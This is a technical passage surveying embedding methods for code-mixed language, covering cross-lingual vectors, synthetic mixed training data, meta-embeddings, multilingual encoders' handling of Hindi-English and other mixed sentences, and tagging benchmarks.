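Three older methods use dictionaries or translated sentences. *Cross-lingual Models of Word Embeddings* (Upadhyay, Faruqui and colleagues, 2016) presents their formulas side by side.

BiCCA starts from separately trained vectors and a dictionary, as MUSE can, but it transforms both languages' vectors. It uses canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the English and Spanish spaces along which the positions of translation pairs correlate most strongly. It keeps only the most correlated directions in the new vectors.

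BiCVM needs sentences paired with their translations. In its simplest form, a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, and training adjusts the words until a sentence and its translation have similar sums. Setting every vector to zero would achieve that perfectly, so the loss also involves a random sentence:

loss = max(0, δ + ‖v − w‖² − ‖v − n‖²)

Here v, w and n are the vectors of a sentence, its translation and the random sentence. The loss is zero once w is closer to v than n is, by a margin of at least δ.

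BiSkip needs translated sentences in which each word is also linked to its counterpart. It extends skip-gram, a standard method that trains a word's vector to predict the words around it. If Spanish v is linked to English w, BiSkip also trains v to predict the English words around w:

cross-lingual loss = − the sum of log P(c | v) over all linked pairs (v, w) and all neighbours c of w

A matching term trains English words to predict the neighbours of their Spanish counterparts.

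### Why good translations may not help with mixing

Khanuja and colleagues object to training a word to predict the neighbours of its translation, because this may train it on contexts in which no bilingual would use it. In the pair *a new car* and *un carro nuevo*, *nuevo* is linked to *new*, so BiSkip trains *nuevo* to predict *a* and *car*. But Poplack's equivalence constraint rules out both *a nuevo car* and *a car nuevo*.

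Taken literally, the objection applies only to BiSkip, because the losses of MUSE, BiCCA and BiCVM have no such term. A broader version applies to all four, because they aim to bring translations together and their usual training data contains no mixed sentences. Pratapa, Choudhury and Sitaram (2018), in *Word Embeddings for Code-Mixed Language Processing*, point out that mixed text has word combinations that neither language has alone. For example, English verbs occur with the Hindi verb for "do", as in *donate karna*. Meanings can also narrow in mixed text. English *school* can mean a group of fish, but in a mostly Spanish sentence it nearly always means a place of education.

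*Code-switching Language Modeling With Bilingual Word Embeddings*, a study of Egyptian Arabic and English, gives some support to the broader objection. Hamed, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of vectors on the same 1.9 million social media sentences, 123,445 of them mixed, plus 38,154 translated sentence pairs. They also tried two ordinary methods, skip-gram and CBOW, on all the sentences pooled together. Skip-gram predicts a word's neighbours from the word, while CBOW predicts the word from its neighbours.

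They scored the vectors on purity and perplexity. Purity measures how well an automatic grouping of Arabic and English words matches categories such as fruits and professions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model that starts from the vectors predicts transcribed speech, most of which mixes the two languages. Lower perplexity is better.

| Vectors | Purity, both languages | Perplexity |
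|---|---|---|
| No pretrained vectors | – | 291.5 |
| BiCVM, word-pair version | 23.1% | 217.7 |
| BiSkip | 41.6% | 220.9 |
| BiCCA on skip-gram vectors | 43.0% | 241.4 |
| BiCCA on BiSkip vectors | 43.0% | 248.9 |
| Pooled skip-gram | 42.3% | 214.5 |
| Pooled CBOW | 43.0% | 193.6 |

Among the four bilingual methods, the ones that grouped words better across languages tended to predict mixed speech worse, so how well a method matches meanings is a poor guide to how useful it is on mixed text. Matching meanings well does no harm in itself, though, since pooled CBOW tied for the best purity and had by far the lowest perplexity. Much of that lead seems to come from the choice of CBOW, because pooled skip-gram barely beat BiCVM. When Hamed and colleagues trained the language model on social media instead of speech, pooled skip-gram did worse than BiSkip.

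### Training on synthetic mixed sentences

Pratapa and colleagues wanted vectors that reflect real mixing, but large collections of mixed text are scarce, so they generated mixed sentences from about 4.5 million English-Spanish translation pairs. A program parses the English sentence, uses the word links to transfer the parse to the Spanish one, and produces the mixtures that satisfy the equivalence constraint. A single pair can give a very large number of these, so they kept two per pair, about 8 million in all. They chose the two either at random or so that the switch-point fraction resembled that of real mixed text. They then added the original single-language sentences and trained ordinary skip-gram vectors on the combined text.

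They tested the vectors by classifying the sentiment of 2,103 mixed tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and by tagging parts of speech in 982 mixed utterances from conversations in Miami. They used a tenth of each set as test data. The table gives F1 for sentiment and accuracy for tagging.

| Vectors | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Parts of speech at switch points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretrained vectors | 54.4 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
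| BiCCA | 57.6 | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| BiCVM | 64.3 | 82.0 | 70.6 |
| BiSkip | 61.5 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| Synthetic, random choice | 62.0 | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| Synthetic, realistic switching | 64.6 | 84.9 | 75.3 |

The vectors trained on sentences with realistic switching scored highest in every column and were the only ones to do well on both tasks, but their leads over the runners-up were too small to mean much. Sentiment scores varied by about 2 points between runs, and the lead over BiCVM was 0.3. On tagging, even the lead over a tagger with no pretrained vectors was 0.4 points, or about three words in a test set of roughly 770. The gap between all taggers' overall accuracy and their accuracy at switch points was larger, and no vectors came close to removing it.

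In synthetic sentences, as in BiSkip, Spanish words end up among the neighbours of their English counterparts, because a Spanish phrase replaces its English translation. The equivalence constraint removes mixtures that bilinguals would avoid on grammatical grounds. To check whether this matters, Pratapa and colleagues also trained vectors on single-language fragments joined at random, which gave a sentiment score of only 56.0. But joining fragments at random destroys a sentence's meaning as well as its grammar, so we can't tell from the low score how much the constraint contributes. The constraint also doesn't determine which words speakers prefer to borrow. Pratapa and colleagues note that *school* and *vote* are more common than their Hindi translations in Hindi-English text, a preference their generator does not model.

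Khanuja and colleagues later tested vectors trained on 8 million synthetic Spanish-English sentences on more tasks. These vectors again narrowly scored highest on sentiment (62.89, against 62.62 for BiCVM) and part-of-speech tagging (89.37, against 89.20 for BiSkip). On named entities they scored 53.57, slightly below the 54.17 of MUSE with a dictionary, and MUSE also did better at identifying the language of each word. These results give little support to the claim that vectors for mixed text need mixed training data.

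Real mixed text might help more than synthetic text. Yadav and Chakraborty trained fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the character sequences inside it, on 140 million English and Spanish tweets and 20 million mixed ones. With these vectors, a sentiment classifier reached an F1 of 67.7 on mixed tweets, compared with 55.4 for MUSE without a dictionary and 56.6 with one. They attribute the gain to the mixed text and the word fragments. The fragments probably matter more, because subword vectors trained on Wikipedia, without the mixed tweets, scored 64.0, about two thirds of the way from MUSE to fastText. The fastText vectors also had the advantage of being trained on tweets, like those in the test data.

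### Letting the tagger choose

A tweet in the Spanish-English data reads *walking dead le quita el apetito a cualquiera* ("Walking Dead takes away anyone's appetite"). A tagger would do best with English vectors for the title and Spanish vectors for the rest. It could use both without aligning them through a meta-embedding, which combines several existing vectors for the same word into one.

The simplest way to build a meta-embedding is to join the vectors end to end, which loses nothing but makes the result longer with every added source. Averaging avoids the extra length. Bollegala and O'Neill, in *A Survey on Word Meta-Embedding Learning*, call it surprising that averages of vectors from unrelated spaces work well. Both methods treat every source alike, so the Spanish vector of *walking* counts as much as the English one.

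Kiela, Wang and Cho (2018), in *Dynamic Meta-Embeddings for Improved Sentence Representations*, replaced the equal shares with weights that a model learns during training on its task. Wang, Cho and Kiela (2018), in *Code-Switched Named Entity Recognition with Embedding Attention*, adapted the idea to mixed text, and Winata, Lin and Fung (2019), in *Learning Multilingual Meta-Embeddings for Code-Switching Named Entity Recognition*, developed it into multilingual meta-embeddings. For a word with a vector xⱼ from each source j, the calculation has four steps:

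1. Project each vector into a shared space: x′ⱼ = Wⱼxⱼ
2. Give each projected vector a score: sⱼ = a · x′ⱼ + b
3. Turn the scores into weights that add up to one, using a softmax: αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / the sum of exp(sₖ) over all sources k
4. Add up the weighted vectors: u = the sum of αⱼx′ⱼ over all sources j

The scoring formula is from Kiela and colleagues. Winata and colleagues' formula could also mean a separate weight for every number in the vector, but their illustrations show one weight per word and source.

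In a made-up example, Sally's *termino* has a two-number vector from an English source and another from a Spanish source. W swaps the two numbers in the English vector and doubles the second number in the Spanish one. The score is half the sum of the projected numbers, so a = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0.

| Step | English source | Spanish source |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector x | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Projected vector x′ | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
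| Score s | 0.5 | 2 |
| exp(s) | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| Weight α | 1.65 / 9.04 = 0.18 | 7.39 / 9.04 = 0.82 |
| Weighted vector αx′ | (0, 0.18) | (1.64, 1.64) |

The meta-embedding is the sum of the last row, (1.64, 1.82), and consists mostly of the Spanish vector. An unweighted sum would be (2, 3). The tagger doesn't need a label identifying *termino* as Spanish. Whenever it mislabels a word in training, the program adjusts the projections, the scoring numbers and the rest of the tagger, but not the original vectors.

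### Catalan, Portuguese and Celtic vectors

Winata and colleagues tested the method on finding named entities in Spanish-English tweets, with 50,757 tweets for training and 15,634 for testing. Their tagger passes the meta-embeddings through a small transformer and picks the best sequence of labels for the whole tweet. They used fastText vectors for English and Spanish, and a second English set trained on Twitter. They added Catalan and Portuguese vectors because both languages are closely related to Spanish.

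In a second paper, Winata, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Meta-Embeddings for Code-Switching Named Entity Recognition*, extended the method to parts of words. Each language has its own subword tokeniser, so *termino* may have two pieces in one language and three in another, and the pieces do not line up. For each language, a small transformer therefore turns the pieces into one vector, and the softmax step combines these vectors across languages. Another network builds a vector from the word's characters. The final vector places the word, subword and character vectors end to end:

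u = (u_word, u_subword, u_character)

The table gives F1 averaged over five runs. Its last column is for the hierarchical version.

| Source languages | End to end | Equal sum | Learned weights | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish | 65.30 | 64.61 | 65.43 | 66.55 |
| English, Spanish, Catalan, Portuguese | 64.99 | 65.33 | 66.63 | 67.80 |
| English, Spanish, five Celtic languages | 65.79 | 64.95 | 66.56 | 67.02 |
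| Catalan, Portuguese | 58.28 | 60.72 | 61.75 | 63.90 |
| Five Celtic languages | 50.77 | 53.28 | 53.43 | 60.88 |

Combining English and Spanish clearly helped, since the English vectors alone scored 62.75 and the Spanish ones 62.91. Learning the weights added less. It gained 0.13 points over placing the vectors end to end with only English and Spanish, far less than the variation between runs, and 1.30 points over the equal sum with Catalan and Portuguese added. Kiela and colleagues had found no significant difference between learned and equal weights on English tasks. In 2021, Winata and colleagues compared the three methods again on five tagging tasks in three language pairs, and the methods' average scores were within 0.3 points of one another. The learned weights do look sensible, though. In a tweet that Winata and colleagues examined, the Spanish words *ti*, *te* and *ponen* drew mostly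 on the Spanish vectors.

Catalan and Portuguese vectors did surprisingly well without any English or Spanish ones, scoring 61.75, only a point below the English vectors. Many words have the same spelling in Spanish and its relatives, such as *casa* ("house"), and names often keep their spelling in every language. The Celtic vectors (Breton, Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Manx) scored 8 points lower, as expected of more distant languages. Yet when added to English and Spanish, they helped about as much as Catalan and Portuguese did (66.56 against 66.63). Similarity between languages therefore cannot explain the gain from extra languages when English and Spanish vectors are already present. The added vectors may cover more names, or the tagger may benefit from having more adjustable parameters, but the experiments do not separate these explanations.

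Subwords and characters helped most where the word vectors were least suitable. They added about 1 point to English and Spanish and more than 7 to the Celtic languages. Nearly all of the Celtic gain came from subwords, which alone raised the score to 60.19.

In the same paper, English and Spanish vectors aligned with MUSE scored only 60.89 or 61.49, depending on which language was mapped onto the other. The comparison with 67.80 is uneven because the MUSE vectors were used without subwords, characters or extra languages. But they also scored below the Spanish vectors alone (62.91), so alignment seems not to have helped. For this task, the tagger did better when it learned its own projections from the labelled tweets than when it was given vectors already aligned for translation.

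### What replaced these methods

The weights in multilingual meta-embeddings depend only on the word itself, so *once* gets the same mixture of embeddings in every sentence, and the layers above have to separate its English and Spanish meanings. Kiela and colleagues also tried weights that depend on the rest of the sentence, but these helped little on their English tasks.

Multilingual encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R replaced static vectors in most work on mixed text, although small hierarchical meta-embeddings still performed about as well as some of these encoders in 2021. Large language models have since replaced the encoders in many of the same tasks. Some work on low-resource languages still uses aligned static vectors. *Edeflip* (2025) uses the Procrustes step to translate words between English and Yoruba, with a human-made dictionary because adversarial initialization needs too much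 computing power.

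## Where multilingual encoders place a mixed sentence

MUSE, BiCCA and BiSkip are designed to place translations close together. mBERT and XLM-R also do this, but as a side effect of training to predict missing words, without a dictionary or translated sentences. Researchers can translate a mixed sentence fully into each of its two languages and measure how close an encoder places it to each translation.

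### Learning from missing words

Both encoders learned by masked language modelling. The training program picks 15% of the subwords in a passage, blanks out most of them, swaps a few for random ones, and adjusts the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. mBERT also learned to judge whether one passage follows another. mBERT learned from Wikipedia, and XLM-R from a much larger web crawl that included a little romanised Hindi.

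The usual explanation for why translations end up close together is that a model of limited size does better if it works out meaning in one way for all its languages and chooses the exact word near the end. For example, the same twelve layers have to fill in the missing last word of both *She drank a glass of water* and its Spanish translation, *Bebió un vaso de agua*. They can work out "something to drink" in the same way for both sentences before choosing *water* or *agua*. Names, numbers and punctuation look alike in many languages and may help the model align them. They are probably not essential, since Pires and colleagues found that mBERT could tag parts of speech in Hindi after learning to tag them only in Urdu, which has a different script.

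This training does not directly reward a model for giving translations similar sentence vectors, and Mazumder and Anil note that multilingual encoders are trained on little mixed text. Winata and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that predicting masked words is not the best way to learn to represent mixed text.

### Picking one sentence out of eleven

The most detailed measurements are for Hindi and English. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) merged three collections, including *PHINC*, that pair mixed sentences with English translations. After removing duplicates and very short sentences, they had 21,139 triples, each with an English sentence, a Hindi sentence in Devanagari and a mixed sentence in Latin letters. They also studied models trained further on mixed text, but the results here are for mBERT and XLM-R as released, on a test set of one fifth of the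 triples.

The test is a multiple-choice question. The encoder turns a sentence in one language into a vector q, the query. It does the same for eleven candidates in another language: the query's counterpart and ten other sentences of similar length. Each candidate k gets a score, and the highest score wins:

score = q · k

Given the English sentence "So you donate to the Divya Bharti temple marriage centre", the program would have to pick *To tum divya bharti mandir marriage kendra ko donate karna* from eleven posts. Guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices using vectors from the last layer.

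| Query and candidates | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 74.87 | 58.81 |
| Hindi to English | 33.80 | 54.33 |
| English to mixed | 54.75 | 50.56 |
| Mixed to English | 42.90 | 50.67 |
| Hindi to mixed | 26.30 | 38.37 |
| Mixed to Hindi | 39.05 | 40.46 |

Averaged over both directions, mBERT scores 54% for English and Hindi, 49% for English and mixed, and 33% for Hindi and mixed. XLM-R's averages are 57%, 51% and 39%. The order stays the same with 100 wrong candidates instead of ten. Mazumder and colleagues conclude from this order that mixed sentences occupy an outlying region, "weakly anchored to either monolingual language". However, all the scores are well above chance, so "weakly" is relative to how well each encoder connects English and Hindi.

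mBERT finds the Hindi translation of an English sentence 75% of the time but the English translation of a Hindi sentence only 34% of the time. It finds the English translation more often when the sentence is mixed than when it is all Hindi. A dot product is the same in either order, so each translation pair has the same score in both directions, and the difference between 75% and 34% comes from the competing candidates.

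For example, two Hindi sentences might have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), and their English translations (1, 1) and (2, −1). The second number distinguishes the two meanings. The 5 is common to all the Hindi vectors and has nothing to do with meaning.

| Query | Score of first candidate | Score of second candidate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Hindi sentence (5, 1) | 6 | 9 | wrong |
| Second Hindi sentence (5, −1) | 4 | 11 | right |
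| First English sentence (1, 1) | 6 | 4 | right |
| Second English sentence (2, −1) | 9 | 11 | right |

All the English queries return the right answer, but only half the Hindi queries do. The 5 that both Hindi vectors share biases every Hindi query toward the second English sentence, whatever the query means. Subtracting the average Hindi vector, (5, 0), from both Hindi vectors removes this bias, and both queries then return the right answer.

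Something like this probably affects mBERT. When Mazumder and colleagues plotted its sentence vectors in two dimensions, the English, Hindi and mixed sentences formed three separate clusters, so the vectors of each kind share something besides meaning. The imbalance also appears suddenly. In one variant of the test, the Hindi-to-English score fell from 69% in layer 11 to 40% in layer 12, and the Hindi-to-mixed score fell from 43% to 31%, while the scores in the opposite directions rose slightly. If the last layer had only lost information about meaning, the scores in both directions should have fallen. mBERT's 33.80 is therefore poor evidence of how well it relates Hindi to English, since raw dot products are a crude way to compare vectors that weren't trained for it.

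### One layer or twelve

A second set of scores seems to contradict the conclusion about weak anchoring. In the rows headed "Mean Retrieval", XLM-R scores between 66% and 69% on all three pairs, in both directions. "Mean" here refers to an average over layers, not to mean pooling, which makes a sentence vector by averaging the vectors of its words. An appendix gives the same figures under the heading "Mean layer", and the scores for the twelve layers average to nearly the same values. From Hindi to mixed, for example, they average 66.7, compared with 66.24 in the "Mean" row.

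The next table shows what went into such averages, giving the percentage of correct choices at selected layers, averaged over the two directions. The figures come from the variant in which the program selected the incorrect candidates by similarity. Mazumder and colleagues intended this variant to be harder, but by their description it favoured less similar sentences, and mBERT scored slightly higher on it than with random candidates.

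| Layer | mBERT: English–Hindi | mBERT: English–mixed | mBERT: Hindi–mixed | XLM-R: English–Hindi | XLM-R: English–mixed | XLM-R: Hindi–mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 51 | 38 | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 60 | 57 | 48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 76 | 57 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 77 | 55 | 42 | 48 | 48 | 47 |
| 11 | 71 | 53 | 41 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| 12 | 58 | 55 | 38 | 56 | 51 | 39 |

The perfect scores for XLM-R are hard to believe. They would mean that the model's accuracy at matching romanised sentences with Devanagari ones rises from 57% after one layer to nearly 100% after two, then falls by half by layer 8. A tie could produce such scores without any matching. If all eleven dot products are equal, for instance because one very large number in every vector swamps the rest, a program that lists the right sentence first and keeps the first maximum will always choose correctly.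 Whether this happened is unknown, but averages that include these layers deserve little trust.

The three pairs score almost equally even without those layers, though. Over layers 7 to 11, XLM-R averages 51% for English and Hindi, 51% for English and mixed, and 50% for Hindi and mixed. Its gap is almost entirely in layer 12. That layer feeds the prediction of the missing subword, so its output has to be specific to a language and script, which may be why sentences in different scripts move apart there. Scores this similar could also mean that many of the choices depend on something other than meaning, such as user names, numbers or emoji that translation leaves unchanged.

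In mBERT the gap is present in most layers and is widest in the middle. The "Mean" row shows only a small gap, about 60% for English and Hindi and 58% for English and mixed, but the separate layers average 68% and 55%, so the row is probably wrong. A repeat of the test with Hindi from a different translation system also gave a wide gap, 65% against 52%. The English–mixed average changed by about 6 points in that repeat, although the English and mixed sentences were the same.

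The evidence for weak anchoring is fairly consistent for mBERT but limited to the last layer for XLM-R. In both models, the connection with Hindi is weaker.

### Machine-translated Hindi and Latin letters

The way the triples were made could produce the same ranking. People translated the mixed sentences into English. Two of the three collections, which supplied 71% of the sentences before filtering, had no Hindi versions, so Mazumder and colleagues generated them with Google Translate, apparently from the English. The English and Hindi sentences are then one machine translation apart, and machine translations tend to be literal. The mixed sentence is one human translation from the English and two translations from the Hindi, which also carries over anything the human translator changed or left out. Even for a perfect encoder, the pairs might be harder in that order, which matches the results.

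Mazumder and colleagues checked the translations by replacing Google's with those of IndicTrans2, a system built for Indian languages. The last-layer scores changed by about 2 points at most, which shows that the choice of translation system matters little. But IndicTrans2 also translates from English, so the Hindi is still two translation steps from the mixed sentence. Hindi translated by people directly from the mixed sentences would be a better check.

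The comparison also cannot separate the effect of mixing from the effect of romanisation, because all the Hindi sentences are in Devanagari and all the mixed ones are in Latin letters. The post about the marriage centre shares *donate*, *marriage* and the name *Divya Bharti* with its English translation, apart from capitalisation. It shares none of these strings with a Devanagari translation. An encoder that matched sentences partly by shared subwords would therefore connect mixed text more easily with English than with Hindi.

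Earlier results support this concern. In the tagging test by Pires and colleagues, romanisation hurt mBERT's performance far more than switching did. XLM-R, whose training text included some romanised Hindi, also has a much lower perplexity than mBERT on the mixed posts (53 compared with 462), although the two models split text into tokens differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

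One of the three collections could help separate the two effects, because it includes a second version of each mixed sentence with the Hindi words in Devanagari. If mBERT matched those versions with Hindi about as well as it matches English with Hindi, romanisation would be the main cause of the gap. A test of wholly Hindi sentences in Latin letters would also help, by measuring the effect of romanisation without language mixing.

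### Measuring reliance on English

Mazumder and colleagues also used three other measures, which don't require a program to choose among candidates. The first, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the arrangement of whole sets of sentences. X is a table with one row for each English sentence vector, and Y is a table with the matching mixed sentences in the same order. After subtracting the average row from each table, to give X̃ and Ỹ, the formula is

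CKA(X, Y) = ‖X̃ᵀỸ‖² / (‖X̃ᵀX̃‖ × ‖ỸᵀỸ‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and in effect measures whether sentences that lie close together in English also have mixed versions that lie close together. Subtracting the average removes offsets like the 5 in the Hindi example. CKA also ignores rotation, so two languages could score 1 even if translations were far apart, as with the toy vectors for *dog* and *perro* before MUSE rotates one set onto the other.

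In mBERT, the CKA between English and Hindi peaks at about 0.56 around layers 6 to 8. Mixed text peaks in the early layers, at about 0.52 with English and 0.33 with Hindi, and then declines. By this measure, mixed text at its peak is nearly as similar to English as Hindi is, but it is again less similar to Hindi.

The second measure estimates how much each word contributes to the sentence vector. A method called integrated gradients starts with blank word embeddings, changes them in small steps into the real ones, and adds up each word's effect on the length of the sentence vector. The words then get ranks, with the most influential first, and each word's importance is

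RI(w) = 1 / rank(w)

Suppose the importance ranks in *marriage kendra ko donate karna* are *marriage* 1, *kendra* ("centre") 2, *donate* 3, *karna* 4 and *ko* 5. The reciprocal ranks average (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.67 for the English words and (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 3 = 0.32 for the Hindi words. In the real data, every model gave English words substantially higher importance. Mazumder and colleagues take this as a sign that the models interpret mixed text largely through English.

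The invented ranks could also come from a model that relies on content words in any language. Where Hindi is the matrix language, it supplies grammatical words such as *ko*, while English supplies mostly nouns and verbs, so such a model would seem to rely on English. Comparing English nouns with Hindi nouns would test this. The measure also captures only the vector's length, and a word can change a vector's direction, and so what it represents, without making it longer.

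The third measure asks how well the vectors of one language predict those of the mixed sentences. A linear regression predicts each mixed vector from its English counterpart, its Hindi counterpart or both, and the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty, is

ΔH = H(mixed) − H(mixed | predictors)

If the vectors are normally distributed, entropy depends only on their spread. For a single number, ΔH is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the original variance to the variance left after the prediction. An English predictor that leaves a quarter of the variance reduces entropy by ½ ln 4 = 0.69, and a Hindi predictor that leaves half reduces it by ½ ln 2 = 0.35. For longer vectors, the determinant of the covariance matrix replaces the variance.

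In all the models, English reduced the uncertainty more than Hindi did, and the two together reduced it most. Mazumder and colleagues infer that Hindi in Devanagari adds information that English lacks. That may be true, but a regression with extra predictors almost always fits its own data better, even if those predictors are noise. The joint result is informative only if the regression was tested on sentences that were not used to fit it. English also benefits from a shared script, shared words and a direct human translation, so its larger effect need not come from a preference inside the model.

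### Other language pairs

Language pairs that share a script avoid part of this problem. *Code-switched inspired losses for generic spoken dialog representations* (2021) tested whether mBERT and other models could find the utterance that did not belong in dialogues in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Performance fell by about 15% when the preceding dialogue was in two languages instead of one. All five languages use Latin letters, so romanisation cannot explain the drop. But these dialogues switch language between utterances, and a lower score doesn't show where the model placed those utterances.

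Laureano De Leon, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee (2024) concluded in *Code-Mixed Probes Show How Pre-Trained Models Generalise On Code-Switched Text* that pretrained models generalise effectively to code-switched text. They used natural, well-formed mixed sentences with translations into both languages, and their tests included whether models represent the meaning of the mixed and translated versions consistently. This need not contradict the less favourable Hindi–English results. A model can keep much of a sentence's meaning while placing its translations closer to each other than to the mixed version, and well-formed sentences contain much less of the irregular spelling found in social media posts.

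Encoders trained to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning might do better. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (2026), a study of speech recognition, used such an encoder on 80 pairs of Persian–English sentences. Each pair had a correct transcript and a speech recogniser's version, which could write the English words in a different script. In a two-dimensional plot, the two kinds of transcript were well mixed, unlike mBERT's separate clusters. This is weak evidence, because the plot covered only 80 pairs and the two transcripts in each pair were nearly the same sentence.

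The result for Qwen3-Embedding, a more recent model built for comparing texts, is less encouraging. Mazumder and colleagues gave it a combined score of 22.1, compared with 14.2 for mBERT and 39.5 for XLM-R. The score is the average retrieval accuracy minus penalties for differences between directions and between language pairs. Because it combines three quantities, it doesn't show whether mixed sentences were the problem.

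### Decoder models and the grammatical frame

Most current large language models are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines ten of them, from Aya-Expanse-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, using questions that mix English with one of nine other languages. Each question has an English version, a translation and two mixed forms. One keeps English grammar, as in *Who wrote 오만과 편견?*, where the Korean words are the title of *Pride and Prejudice*. The other, *누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?*, asks the same question with Korean grammar and an English title.

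They averaged the vectors of the words in each question and measured cosine similarity. In many models even unrelated questions have a high cosine, so they rescaled each similarity s using μ, the average for random pairs of questions:

s′ = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

anchor bias = s′(mixed, English) − s′(mixed, other language)

If μ is 0.90, cosines of 0.95 and 0.93 become 0.5 and 0.3, and the anchor bias is 0.2. A positive value means the mixed question lies closer to its English version. Over the upper half of the layers, the bias averaged +0.246 for questions with English grammar and −0.320 for those with the other language's grammar. The sign changed in the same way in all ten models.

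The two forms differed in their share of English tokens (59% in the first and 40% in the second) as well as in grammar. In two models that Park and colleagues checked, a clear difference remained among questions with a balanced share of tokens. It also remained when Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese replaced English. But when they kept the words and changed only their order, the words determined which language the question was closer to, and the grammatical frame changed only by how much. The result is therefore weaker than it first appears, since a model places a mixed question closer to the language that supplies most of its words, and grammar shifts it further toward one language or the other.

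Anchor bias is a difference, so it cannot show whether a mixed question is close to both versions or far from both. It does raise some doubt about a general reliance on English, since questions built on another language's grammar ended up closer to that language. The Hindi–English posts, by contrast, ended up closer to English in mBERT and XLM-R. Those models are older and are encoders, so the comparison is loose, but script may explain some of the contrast. When Park and colleagues wrote the same Hindi questions in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the difference in anchor bias between the two grammatical forms rose from 1.08 to 3.74. Changing only the script can therefore move a mixed sentence a long way relative to its translations.

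## Naming entities and parts of speech in mixed sentences

The position of a mixed sentence relative to its translations is only indirect evidence of what a model can do with it. Labeling words is a more direct test, because annotators have marked a right answer for every word. Researchers have also compared mixed-language embeddings most directly on this test.

### CALCS, GLUECoS and LinCE

Much of the labelled data comes from the workshops on Computational Approaches to Linguistic Code-Switching (CALCS). Several of them ran a shared task, in which organisers release labelled data and teams compete on the same test set. According to Khanuja and colleagues, the 2014 and 2016 workshops ran shared tasks on identifying the language of each word. The 2018 workshop ran one on named entities in text that mixes Spanish with English, and in text that mixes Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written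 variety, with Egyptian Arabic, the everyday spoken variety in Egypt.

Named entities are rare in the Spanish-English tweets. *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025), a set of tests for large language models, uses a sample of 1,000 of them. The sample's label counts add up to 209 entities of nine types, including 82 people and 47 places but only five events. Of the 12,139 tokens, 97.5% belong to no entity, so a program that labels no entities has an accuracy of 97.5% and an F1 of zero.

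GLUECoS and LinCE, both from 2020, collect such datasets so that researchers can test one model on many tasks. GLUECoS covers Spanish-English and Hindi-English, with six tasks: language identification, part-of-speech tagging, named entities, sentiment, question answering, and judging whether one statement follows from another. LinCE adds Nepali-English and the Arabic pair, and has machine translation instead of the last two tasks.

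GLUECoS and LinCE reuse existing corpora but divide them differently. For Spanish-English part-of-speech tagging, both draw on recorded conversations from Miami. GLUECoS uses 2,758 sentences, while LinCE uses 42,911, split into 27,893 for training, 4,298 for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 10,720 for testing. The Spanish-English tweets with entity labels have at least three test sets, from the shared task, GLUECoS and LinCE. Hierarchical meta-embeddings, which combine word, subword and character vectors from several languages, averaged 67.80 on the shared task's test set but scored 63.06 on LinCE's. mBERT scored 59.69 in GLUECoS and 64.05 in LinCE. Differences of 4 or 5 points between papers can therefore come from the choice of test tweets and training data.

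### mBERT against static vectors in 2020

Khanuja and colleagues used GLUECoS to compare static vectors with mBERT. The table gives the number of sentences for training, development and testing, followed by F1 averaged over five runs. The baseline uses no cross-lingual vectors. The next column gives the highest score among MUSE, BiCVM, BiSkip and vectors trained on synthetic mixed text. The last column gives the best earlier result Khanuja and colleagues cite, which is accuracy rather than F1 for UD and Miami tagging.

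| Corpus | Sentences | Baseline | Best static vectors | mBERT | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-English entities | 27,366 / 3,420 / 3,421 | 47.90 | 54.17 | 59.69 | 69.17 |
| Hindi-English entities | 2,467 / 308 / 309 | 71.52 | 72.37 | 74.96 | 78.14 |
| Spanish-English tagging (Miami) | 2,192 / 274 / 274 | 88.78 | 89.37 | 93.33 | 95.39 |
| Hindi-English tagging (UD) | 1,384 / 215 / 215 | 77.49 | 78.06 | 87.16 | 90.53 |
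| Hindi-English tagging (FG) | 2,104 / 263 / 264 | 60.88 | 61.03 | 63.42 | 80.80 |

mBERT beat the static vectors on every corpus. Except on Spanish-English entities, where MUSE with a dictionary gained 6 points, the static vectors hardly improved on the baseline. But mBERT had learned from far more text, as Khanuja and colleagues point out, and it also came with its own tagger, while the static vectors fed a smaller network.

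The 69.17 for Spanish-English entities came from hierarchical meta-embeddings in 2019. That is nearly 10 points above mBERT, but the meta-embeddings were trained on almost twice as many tweets and tested on a different set. On LinCE's test set, a single hierarchical model scored a point below mBERT, so most of the lead probably came from the difference in data.

The FG row shows how much a score can depend on test conditions. The corpus comes from a 2016 tagging contest. *Switch Point biased Self-Training* (Chopra et al., 2021) reports an accuracy of 86.38 for mBERT on what appears to be the same corpus, 23 points above its F1 in GLUECoS. A likely explanation is that GLUECoS uses finer labels ("FG" may stand for "fine-grained"), though the difference between accuracy and F1 could also contribute.

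### Small meta-embeddings against large encoders

Winata and colleagues (2021) ran the fullest comparison of embeddings on mixed text, using five LinCE tasks. They scored the three named-entity tasks with F1 and the two part-of-speech tasks with accuracy. They trained mBERT-type encoders on each task's labelled sentences. For the meta-embeddings, they kept the word and subword vectors fixed and trained only the character vectors, the combining steps and a small transformer. They also trained the hierarchical model several times and chose each label by a vote across the copies, a method called ensembling.

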